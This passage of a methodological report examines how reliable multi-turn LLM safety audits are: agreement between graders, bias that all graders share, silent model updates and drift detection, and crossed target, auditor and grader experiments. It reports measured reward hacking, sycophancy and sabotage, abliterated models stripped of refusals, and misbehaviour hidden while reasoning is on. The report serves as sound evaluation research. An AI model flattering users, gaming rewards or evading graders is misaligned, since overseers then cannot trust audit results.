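| Procedure | Opus 5 against itself | Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adjusts a difficulty set by the rulebook | 2.9% of outcomes changed | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| The model sets the difficulty itself | 15.9% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

Two graders with identical tendencies would still disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with itself on repeated rulings. On the proposals that all the runs shared, this baseline was 4.4% with the rulebook's number and 14.7% without it. Changing the model added only about 3 percentage points under either procedure, and nine games are too few to confirm that effect. Without the repeated rulings, the 17.5% disagreement between the two models would have looked like a large difference between them.

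A number in the rulebook makes rulings more consistent but not necessarily correct, and Epstein did not test which rulings were right. The experiment also does not show that rubric-based grading of AI conversations behaves the same way.

### Agreement in multi-turn audits

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree often by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

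κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Office study, Claude and Gemini gave the same verdict on 78% of claims. With pass rates of 63.5% and 41.7%, they would agree by chance on 48% (0.635 × 0.417 + 0.365 × 0.583). Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.58. For the other two pairs of graders, kappa was 0.72 and 0.77.

Pulipaka and colleagues compared their sycophancy grader with people. They used a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, for scores from 1 to 4:

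| Comparison | Sycophancy | Calibrated validation |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The grader with the median of three people | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| The grader with one person, on held-out transcripts | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The grader agreed with the median of three scores better than two people agreed with each other, but the median is easier to match because it is steadier than one person's score. On the held-out transcripts, the grader's agreement with one person was only slightly higher than the agreement between two people measured on the other transcripts. This comparison is also rough, because the transcripts differ and no second person scored the held-out ones.

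People gave a transcript the same score only 53% to 55% of the time, although their scores were within one point in more than 90% of cases. One point can still separate a pass from a failure. In a separate test based on SycEval, a benchmark that uses a scripted rebuttal to challenge a model's answers, two graders judged the same answers, and one flagged 93 as sycophantic while the other flagged 40.

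Slater and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha* to measure agreement among the three models that graded their Petri audits of coding agents. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. Much of the disagreement involved MiniMax M2.5, whose rankings correlated with those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 at only 0.60 to 0.73, while the other two correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.92. No humans graded these transcripts, so it is unclear whether MiniMax was less accurate or the other two made the same mistake.

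Like a generalizability coefficient, alpha depends on how much the transcripts differ. On realism, it was between −0.04 and 0.15, partly because most scores fell within a narrow band, where even small disagreements are large relative to the spread of scores. Alpha for reward hacking was probably raised by the wide spread in scores, which averaged from 1.3 to 9.1 across the experimental conditions. The same graders would probably have a lower alpha in an audit where most transcripts were similar.

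Changing the rubric can change a study's conclusion even if the graders stay the same. In the audits described earlier that used a library of codebases, reward-hacking scores on Petri's ten-point scale fell for three of the four auditor–target pairs. When Slater and colleagues rescored the same audits with a yes/no rubric, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the coarser scale, which cannot show a change from serious to mild misbehavior.

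### Bias that all the graders share

Variance components and measures of grader agreement come from comparing graders with one another or with themselves, so they cannot reveal an error that all the graders make. If every grader adds b points to every transcript's score, the overall mean μ becomes μ + b, but the deviations from the mean, and therefore the variance components, stay the same.

A shared bias that affects only some transcripts is worse, because it makes the audit look more reliable. Suppose a polite transcript and a blunt one both deserve a 5, but three graders all give the polite one a 3 and the blunt one a 5. The variance between graders is zero, but the two-point difference between the transcripts is false. If one target tends to be more polite than the others, this false difference inflates the target variance, as does the bias toward longer answers described earlier.

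Adding or rotating graders does not remove a bias they all share. Rotation reproduces the panel's average, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, includes that bias. Panels can still correct errors that only some graders make. On Chatbot Arena, Messing averaged three graders' 1-to-5 ratings over five wordings, and the averages matched individual human votes in 72.5% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for a single grader. When the graders chose directly between the two answers, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

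An evaluator can estimate the bias that a panel's graders share by having people score a random sample of the transcripts and subtracting their scores from the panel's. The average difference estimates the size and direction of the bias, which kappa does not show. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 50 labeled transcripts give a standard error of 1.2/√50, or 0.17. That is small enough to detect a bias of half a point, but not a tenth of a point.

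A comparison between targets needs labels for each target, because graders may favor one of them. With 50 labels per target, the estimated difference in bias has a standard error of 0.24. The sample must also include transcripts that the graders passed, because misbehavior that every grader missed won't appear in the flagged ones. Reading only flagged transcripts can still expose false alarms, as in AISI's sabotage study.

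Human labels have errors too. If one person labels the whole sample, that person's harshness becomes part of the estimated bias. Having several people score the same transcripts can average out their individual differences, but they may share a bias, such as leniency toward a confident answer on a subject none of them knows well. For checkable claims, such as whether a target ran the tests it reported, a record of what happened is better evidence than another opinion.

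## Repeating an audit over time: model versions and silent changes

People may rely on an audit for months, and the company that serves the model can change the model in that time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had four models screen startups for investment in September 2025. A year later, only one of the four was still available under the same identifier through the same service.

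### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (2026) sorts changes after release into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a developer may retrain or compress. The system layer surrounds the weights and includes safety filters and the rules that route requests. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the programming interface (API) to the same model. Known examples include:

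| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, described below |
| System prompt | Three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on X with a modified prompt |
| Filter | Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 in July 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights |
| Routing | Google's decision in October 2026 to answer requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash |
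| Serving software | OpenAI's changes to its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter an unchanged model's output |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports the Grok incidents. Facchini found the last three examples in the providers' documents.

An *alias*, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, is a name the provider points to the current version of a model. A *dated identifier*, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, refers to one snapshot. An auditor should use the dated identifier where one exists, but it does not hold everything in the table constant. Of the companies Facchini reviewed, Anthropic made the firmest promise to keep a pinned model unchanged, and even that promise excluded infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

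Dated identifiers also expire. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, although its stated policy is to give six months' notice for such models.

### Two incidents

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users complained that it flattered them too much. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery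 and then restored the earlier model. An outside auditor testing "GPT-4o" that week could have tested three different configurations.

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping faults in how it served Claude. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This fault affected 0.8% of that model's requests in early August and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that could make the model miss its most probable next token. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

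Partial faults like these are hard to detect from an average score. A fault that adds 5 points to each affected run raises the average by 0.04 points if it affects 0.8% of runs and by 0.8 points if it affects 16%. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server would probably stay there.

### Repeated measurements of hosted models

The best-known early study, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly different versions, so the study did not test whether a model can change while its name stays the same.

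Facchini did test this. Each model judged one startup pitch 5,400 times, with founders who differed only in name, pronouns and university. The main measure was how much more money the model gave to founders from elite universities, expressed as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The 95% intervals extend about 0.05 either way:

| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
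|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (dated identifier) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025 version) | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |

On byte-identical prompts, GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities fell by 0.10 over the year (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17), and its preference for French over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects found a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005). But when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as a sample from a larger pool, no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that the model's treatment of these particular names changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one effect changed for founders in general.

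In a multi-turn example, Kirgis and colleagues had the model Kimi K2 play a trusting, easily led user in 14 conversations of 20 turns, and compared the results with an earlier benchmark that used the same scenarios. In August 2025, gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as protective behavior, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, which suggests that the auditor and grader had stayed about the same.

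However, GPT-4o is a weak control. It was also behind an alias, and its behavior was so one-sided that the effect of a modest change in the auditor might not have been visible. Each scenario had only one conversation per date, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Because gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias, OpenAI may have pointed it at a new model.

A single summary score can miss a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned Claude model in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while a related one stayed the same. Facchini compared DeepSeek V3.1 with its successor and found that, among funded founders, the extra amount given to elite founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but their advantage in the chance of getting funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amount would have reported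 an improvement.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in models' token probabilities rather than in their behavior. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of observation. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved hosted copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The method costs about $0.14 per model per year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway returned the probabilities it needs. It also cannot show whether a change came from the weights or the serving software, or whether the model became more deceptive, so it is best used to trigger a new audit.

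### Why one audit per version is not enough

Suppose the café scenario scores 3 on one version and 5 on the next. With one run each, the difference is:

score 2 − score 1 = (v₂ − v₁) + (r₂ − r₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Here v is the version's expected score on this scenario, and r and e are the run and grading effects from the earlier model. The three terms cannot be separated using one observed score. With the earlier invented variances (0.80 for r and 0.30 for e), the difference between two runs of the same version has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.10), or about 1.5 points. A gap of at least 2 points would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

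Using many scenarios makes the average more stable, but a list of the scenarios whose verdict changed is still unreliable. In the sycophancy study by Pulipaka and colleagues, plain reruns disagreed 29% of the time.

Averaging over scenarios does not remove an error that affects a whole *session*, meaning a batch of runs made at about the same time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's effect appeared to drop from 0.34 to 0.17, and the two intervals are far apart, but within the September session alone the effect had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini therefore interprets the drop as instability. Because each model had only one repeat session, Facchini also cannot say whether Claude's increase was a real change. Model servers are one possible cause of session effects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found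 that an unmodified model's rate of acceptable answers varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

If σ²(s) is the variance between sessions, and an auditor tests each version in k sessions of N conversations, the variance of the difference between two versions is:

2 × [σ²(s)/k + (σ²(r) + σ²(e))/(k·N)]

Suppose session effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points:

| Conversations per version | Standard error of the difference |
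|---|---|
| 100 in one session | 0.32 |
| 1,000 in one session | 0.29 |
| 100 in four sessions of 25 | 0.20 |

An auditor who ignored session effects would report 0.15 for the first design. Spreading the same 100 conversations over four sessions reduces the error more than running 1,000 in one session, and it also lets the auditor estimate the session effect.

### Why drift needs a test

*The Dice Roll Method* gives version and time a separate term in the variance of a score:

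total variance = σ²(sampling) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(model) + σ²(version and time) + σ²(interactions)

Under the protocol, auditors log the model identifier and snapshot date with every call. The analysis treats the version as a fixed effect, so it estimates the difference between versions instead of adding it to the noise.

Averaging scores over dates would hide a lasting change in the model's behavior. Scores of 3.0, 3.1, 4.9 and 5.0 on four successive dates have the same variance as 3.0, 4.9, 3.1 and 5.0, because variance does not depend on order. The first series suggests that an update raised the score after the second date. Its average of 4.0 falls between the old and new scores and represents neither, and including more old dates would move the average further from what users now get.

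Tests for drift can also raise false alarms. The protocol originally used three tests to compare the first and second halves of the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, flagged nothing in the protocol's own brand data, but those data covered only 36 minutes. A second check used other researchers' data, which contained 100 rounds of ChatGPT's answers to politically neutral questions, split into 180 combinations of question and persona. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged no combinations, whereas a regression test flagged 142, because its error estimate breaks down when answers hardly vary. The protocol now recommends replacing that regression with a permutation test and ignoring differences too small to matter in practice.

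A *permutation test* shuffles the date labels many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The labels should be shuffled by session rather than by run, since runs in the same session may share an error. With three sessions on each of two dates, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Four sessions per date allow 70 assignments and a p-value as low as 0.03.

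### A design that can detect drift

A repeated audit needs four things:

- **The same probes and settings on each date.** The auditor model should also stay the same, preferably as an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers.
- **A fixed grader.** *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search results, includes a check for drift partly because the provider of a hosted grader may change it without notice. Regrading some old transcripts alongside the new ones would expose such a change.
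- **An open-weight control model.** The evaluator should host this second target too, because Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes in open-weight models that companies hosted.
- **Several sessions on each date.** Each session should alternate between the target and the control.

The control's weights and software are fixed, so a change in its scores beyond rerun noise must come from the *apparatus*: the auditor, the grader or the code that connects them. Subtracting the control's change from the target's removes any apparatus effect that is the same for both:

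estimated drift = (target₂ − target₁) − (control₂ − control₁)

Suppose the target's average rises from 3.0 to 4.2 and the control's from 2.5 to 2.9. The estimated drift is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. With 20 probes, one run per probe and no session effects, the 95% interval is about −0.1 to 1.7. With five runs per probe, it narrows to about 0.4 to 1.2. These intervals apply only to the 20 probes used.

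The combination of results helps to locate the cause:

| Target's scores | Control's scores | Old transcripts, regraded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The target or the way its provider serves it |
| Changed | Changed | Same | The auditor or the connecting code, possibly along with the target |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | The grader, possibly along with the target |
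| Same | Changed | Either | A real change in the target may be hidden |

When a repeat finds no drift, the auditor should report how large a change the repeat could have missed. Kaplan sets this at 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. In the example above, that comes to 1.3 points with one run per probe and 0.6 points with five. Neither Facchini nor Kirgis and colleagues ran a self-hosted control.

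A control cannot reveal a testing fault that affects only the new version. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a cybersecurity test that stopped reading at the first line break. Because Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, the test recorded an empty reply, and correcting this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 points. If an update made a target start reasoning before it answered, its score on such a test would fall sharply while the control's stayed the same. Reading a few transcripts from each date would reveal the fault.

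Reasoning can also hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. He tested whether each would turn down resources and powers it didn't need. With reasoning on, the rates of acceptable answers differed by only 1.2 percentage points, but with reasoning off, the harmfully trained model's rate was 30 points lower. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose behavior that earlier audits had missed, without changing the weights. Where the provider allows it, an auditor should repeat the probes with reasoning both on and off.

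## Crossed experiments that vary target, auditor and grader together

Swapping one grader for another shows how much scores change, but not whether the swap would change a comparison between two targets. Testing that requires a crossed experiment, in which each of several auditors tests every target and several graders score the transcripts.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026) reports the fullest crossed experiment on multi-turn audits. The team tested SimpleAudit, an open-source audit tool that can run entirely on the user's own computers. Their motivating case was a Norwegian public agency that must choose between models without a Norwegian safety benchmark. Because they had no correct answers to check the scores against, they required the scores to separate models known to differ in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor or grader, and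 stabilize over reruns.

### The SimpleAudit design

The experiment used four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters. The three smaller sizes served as targets, and all four served as auditors and graders. GPT-5 was added later as a stronger auditor and grader.

Each target came in two versions, the ordinary safety-trained model and an "abliterated" copy with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. The two versions should have about the same abilities, so a gap between their scores should reflect the missing refusals.

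The audits covered eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal matters. The grader rated each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and SimpleAudit rescaled the average to a range of 0 to 100. Higher scores indicate safer behavior, the reverse of most Petri dimensions. The researchers reran each combination ten times, which they judged enough for stable scores. Graders of different sizes rescored the same transcripts.

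The auditor and grader had to be at least as large as the target, on the grounds that a weaker model cannot properly probe or grade a stronger one. All four auditors therefore tested the 4B target, but only two tested the 35B target. This rule left 58 of the 96 possible combinations.

The scores separated safe models from their abliterated copies. With 35B and 122B auditors and graders, a randomly chosen run of a safe model outscored a randomly chosen run of its abliterated copy 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the pairing of auditor and grader.

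### What partial η² measures

To compare the three roles, Gautam and colleagues fitted a model with one effect for each:

score = constant + target + auditor + grader + residual

They reported a *partial η²* (eta squared) for each factor. It compares the factor's sum of squares, the squared variation it accounts for once the other two are in the model, with the residual:

partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(residual))

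The other two factors do not appear in the denominator, so partial η² is not a share of the total variance. For all targets together, the three values were 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1. Dividing each value by one minus itself gives the factor's size relative to the residual, and from those ratios one can work out approximate shares. The table gives the published values, with the shares in parentheses:

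| Data | Target | Auditor | Grader | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets | 0.52 (38%) | 0.28 (14%) | 0.25 (12%) | (36%) |
| Safe targets only | 0.86 (50%) | 0.73 (23%) | 0.69 (18%) | (8%) |
| Abliterated targets only | 0.77 (60%) | 0.39 (11%) | 0.40 (12%) | (18%) |
| All targets, with GPT-5 added as auditor and grader | 0.46 (31%) | 0.39 (24%) | 0.18 (8%) | (37%) |

The shares are approximate because the grid is missing some combinations of factors, so the factors' effects overlap and their sums of squares do not add up exactly to the total.

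The target was the largest factor in every fit. Among the safe models, it accounted for more than twice as much variation as the auditor, although the target's value of 0.86 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.90) looks close to the auditor's 0.73 (0.65 to 0.81). Both values are high mainly because the residual was so small.

Partial η² describes the particular models in the experiment and is not a variance component. The experimenter can make it larger by choosing more extreme models. Suppose two targets average 40 and 60, and the residual variance is 100. The variance between the targets is also 100, so partial η² is 0.50. If the targets averaged 20 and 80 instead, the variance between them would be 900 and partial η² would be 0.90, even though the auditing and grading were no more precise.

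A variance component estimates how much targets, auditors or graders differ in a wider population, and a D-study can divide it by the planned number of auditors or graders. A D-study cannot use partial η² this way. Zhu and colleagues, whose analysis of graders the SimpleAudit study extends, estimated variance components. However, a component estimated from a handful of deliberately chosen auditors would be very imprecise. Messing recommends reporting the effect of such fixed choices as a sensitivity alongside the score.

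The target's value in the table is lower for the pooled data than for either half, even though the pooled data include the contrast between safe and abliterated models, which the researchers built to be large. The residual must have grown faster than the target effect. A likely reason is that a stronger auditor lowers the scores of safe models much more than those of abliterated models, which are already near zero. A single auditor effect cannot fit both groups, so the misfit goes into the residual.

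### Do grader differences cancel?

Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between graders cancels out when two targets are compared. The 35B and 122B graders often gave a different severity from GPT-5, the reference grader, but the difference was usually only one step and rarely changed whether a verdict was critical. Such differences look like general strictness, which affects both targets alike. The researchers did not measure how much of the grader effect came from strictness and how much from graders reacting differently to particular targets, and they do not claim that the effect disappears.

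Small graders had a more serious fault, which was underrating severe failures. The 4B grader rated 44% of the transcripts that GPT-5 had called critical or high in severity as low or a pass. The researchers did not recommend the 9B grader either, because it missed too many. The rate was about 10% for the 35B and 122B graders, and 4% for GPT-5 itself when it regraded the same transcripts. No people graded the transcripts, so these rates exclude any failures that GPT-5 missed.

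A grader that misses the same proportion of severe failures for every target still shrinks the measured gap between targets. Suppose one target fails severely in 30% of conversations and another in 10%. If the grader misses 44% of severe failures, the measured rates are about 17% and 6%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 11. With a miss rate of 10%, the gap would be 18 points.

### Why a stronger auditor can hide differences

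A change of auditor works differently because it changes the conversations. These invented scores show what can happen:

| Target | Moderate auditor | Strong auditor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model A | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Safe model B | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Abliterated model | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The average drop of 30 points cancels when A and B are compared. But A falls 15 points more than B, so its lead shrinks from 20 points to 5. This extra drop is an interaction between target and auditor.

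Gautam and colleagues saw this kind of compression with GPT-5 as the auditor, when the differences between the safe models' scores largely disappeared. With the 35B model as grader, replacing the 35B auditor with the 122B one produced a milder version. The chance that a safe run outscored an abliterated run fell from 97% to 89% for the 4B target and from nearly 100% to 91% for the 9B target. These figures are imprecise because each copy had only ten runs. An auditor that is too weak puts too little pressure on the targets to reveal how they differ. The researchers therefore recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the targets.

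This advice suits comparisons, but an outside evaluator who wants to know whether a model can be made to fail at all has good reason to use the strongest auditor available.

The auditor's partial η² rises from 0.28 to 0.39, but because the fitted model has no interaction terms, this figure mainly reflects the average shift between auditors. That shift cancels when targets are compared, just as a grader's strictness does, so the rise does not itself show that auditor differences affect comparisons between targets. The evidence for an interaction between auditor and target comes from the mean scores of the individual targets. The claim that the auditor is the largest source of error in comparisons is plausible, but the study did not estimate that error.

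In the coding audits by Slater and colleagues, changing the auditor mainly shifted the targets' average score for reward hacking, but mainly changed the gap between targets for sycophancy. Their analysis has no separate auditor effect, but the baseline averages allow a comparison of the two auditors. For reward hacking, using Grok 4.5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor raised the average score of the two targets by about 2.7 points and changed the gap between them by only 0.9. For sycophancy, the same change raised the average by less than half a point, while DeepSeek's lead over Grok grew from 2.3 points to 5.0. An analysis of average auditor effects would therefore have found almost nothing in the sycophancy scores. If these averages are about as precise as those behind the codebase reversal, the 95% interval for the 2.7-point increase in DeepSeek's lead runs from roughly 0.7 to 4.7.

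Test results for task-performing agents also depend on the model that plays the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average reward of one GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that one agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the user. Because each result covers only one agent, neither shows whether the difference would cancel when agents are compared. *GAUGE* (2026) tested the same set of agents with two simulators and reports an average reward of 0.32 with Claude Sonnet and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. It warns against comparing absolute rates between simulators, because they lead the same agent into different conversations.

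*TurnFlow* found much less sensitivity to the simulator model when it crossed three simulators with four targets on 100 scenarios. No target's pass rate moved by more than four points, and the same target ranked first with all three simulators. Its lead over the runner-up was 5, 7 and 10 points, a difference that could be due to chance with so few scenarios. In *TurnFlow*, fixed rules decide what the simulated user does next, and the language model only interprets replies and writes messages. Petri's auditor makes those decisions itself, so differences between auditor models can affect the results more.

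### Limits of the SimpleAudit analysis

The missing interactions also include the one between auditor and grader. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of methods for eliciting unwanted behavior, crossed two auditors with two graders on a single target. The effect of changing the auditor depended on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Gemma 4 as the auditor, the measured rate of encouraging self-harm fell by 1.8 points with Gemma as the grader and by 6.4 points with Sonnet. However, the rates were close to 100%, which limits how far they could differ, and the grader may also have influenced which transcripts the method selected.

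The incomplete grid makes interactions harder to estimate. The 4B auditor was paired only with 4B targets, so the additive model cannot detect whether it would affect a 9B target differently. Leaving out poorly supported interactions is defensible in such a design. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and estimated the interactions among four factors, but treated the higher-order ones as merely descriptive because so many combinations were missing.

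The main analysis is also limited to different sizes of Qwen3.5, because every local auditor, grader and target came from that family. It cannot show how much scores would change with an auditor or grader of similar ability from another developer.

The published intervals may be too narrow. They come from resampling the scores 1,000 times, and those scores include different graders' scores for the same conversation. If the resampling treated each score as independent, it overstated how much information the data contain. Resampling whole conversations, with all their grades, would avoid this.

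The model has no term for scenarios either. Gautam and colleagues explain that estimating variation between sets of scenarios would have required many more sets than they could run. But every target faced the same eight scenarios, so they could have used the data to estimate, at least roughly, how targets differ from one scenario to another. Without that estimate, the fits describe only those eight scenarios.

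Their other experiments suggest that the choice of scenarios matters a lot. In one, a fixed grader scored Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models on four Norwegian and three English scenario sets. At 4B, Qwen's average was 6 points higher than Gemma's on the Norwegian sets (23 versus 17) and 60 points higher on the English sets (68 versus 8), although the English sets also covered different subjects. In a separate comparison on 36 Norwegian scenarios, the 4B Borealis model led Gemma by 24 points on healthcare but only 4 on language.

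### The same test on Petri

Gautam and colleagues put Petri 2.0 through the same procedure, with the same scenarios and targets and with the 35B and 122B models as auditors and graders. They followed three of Petri's 38 dimensions through the analysis:

| Dimension | Separates safe from abliterated targets? | Partial η² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | Almost perfectly in all 12 combinations | Target 0.81 among safe models, 0.51 among abliterated ones and 0.20 pooled; auditor and grader at most 0.16 | Pass |
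| Admirable | Yes, abliterated models score lower | Target 0.20, grader 0.26, auditor near 0 (pooled) | Fail, because the target is not clearly the largest factor |
| Unprompted bizarre behavior | Not consistently | Target 0.49 to 0.53; auditor and grader below 0.03 | Fail, because it does not track safety |

For "admirable", the intervals for the target (0.13 to 0.29) and grader (0.18 to 0.33) overlap, so it is unclear which mattered more. The score for bizarre behavior depended almost entirely on the target, but it varied with model size rather than with the missing refusals. A score can therefore depend heavily on the target without measuring safety.

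The pooled value of 0.20 for "concerning" seems too low given the other results. Abliteration raised the 9B target's score by more than 3.5 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the scores of original and abliterated targets hardly overlapped in any combination. A fit that treated the original and abliterated copies as different targets should have given the target a much higher value. The pooled fit may have grouped targets by size alone, which would leave the safety difference in the residual. The separate fits do not have this problem.

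Petri can pass the test easily, since it needs only one of its 38 dimensions to pass. Under this protocol, 13 dimensions never registered anything, and another 8 registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Fourteen responded to abliteration, model size or both. The smaller auditor effect for "concerning" does not show that Petri is less sensitive to its auditor than SimpleAudit, because the Petri analysis compared two neighboring auditor sizes while the SimpleAudit analysis compared four.

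### Where studies estimate interactions

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, shows how much an analysis can miss if it leaves out interactions. The full study collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, using direct prompts and three scaffolds. An analysis of individual answers attributed 15.1% of the variance to the benchmark, 1.5% to the model, 0.5% to the scaffold and 1.9% to the interaction between model and benchmark. Another 77.6% was variation among answers within the same combination of model, benchmark and scaffold.

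In the G-study mentioned earlier, the same model–benchmark interaction accounts for 58.8% of the variance. That analysis used the average for each model–benchmark combination, across five models with complete data, so most of the variation between single answers had averaged out. The published figures are consistent only if the 58.8% excludes general differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which cancel when models are compared. The interaction is therefore the largest component of the differences between models, even though it is small compared with everything that affects a single answer.

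The generalizability coefficient was 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879). It rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, was 0.37 when estimated by restricted maximum likelihood on all six models, and fell to 0 in the data before exclusions. The intervals for all four estimates included 0 and reached at least 0.75. Five or six models are too few to tell whether a combined safety score ranks them well or hardly at all. The study does give good evidence that particular interactions are large. On the sycophancy benchmark, one scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while its average effect across models was close to zero.

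*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem on agent leaderboards. Its main data were 29,923 pass/fail results covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated one coefficient for ranking complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) and another for ranking the underlying models. The coefficient for complete systems, which counts scaffold effects as part of what is being measured, ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. The coefficient for underlying models, which counts them partly as error, ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

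An audit has the same ambiguity, because a ranking can be highly repeatable with one auditor and still change with another. More scenarios will not fix that. On the leaderboards, an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, the expected agreement between model rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

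Squaring the standard deviations from the analysis of all nine benchmarks gives these approximate variances on the log-odds scale:

| Effect | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 |
| Model × task | 0.77 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | 0.30 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 |

Together, the four interactions are about 2.4 times as large as the lasting differences between models.

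### Why the interactions are large

Part of the explanation is that the models differ little on average. Gringras's G-study estimated a standard deviation of only about 2.6 percentage points between models' overall safety. Models with similar averages can still have different strengths, and those differences appear as interactions. The small spread also lowers the coefficient. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports its lowest coefficient, 0.60, for safety calibration and attributes it to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum.

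A new condition may also change the task. The scaffold that moved Opus and Llama in opposite directions splits a question among several calls to the model and then combines the answers. It often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so the model answered the parts as open questions. Similarly, two auditors with the same brief may apply different kinds of pressure, and targets may differ in which kind they resist.

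A floor or ceiling on scores can make an interaction appear. Suppose a strong auditor lowers every target's log-odds of passing by 3. Pass rates of 80% and 60% then fall to about 17% and 7%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. The auditor's effect is the same for both targets on the log-odds scale but looks like an interaction in percentages. This could explain some of the compression in the SimpleAudit scores. It cannot explain the leaderboard interactions, because Hardy and colleagues estimated those on the log-odds scale.

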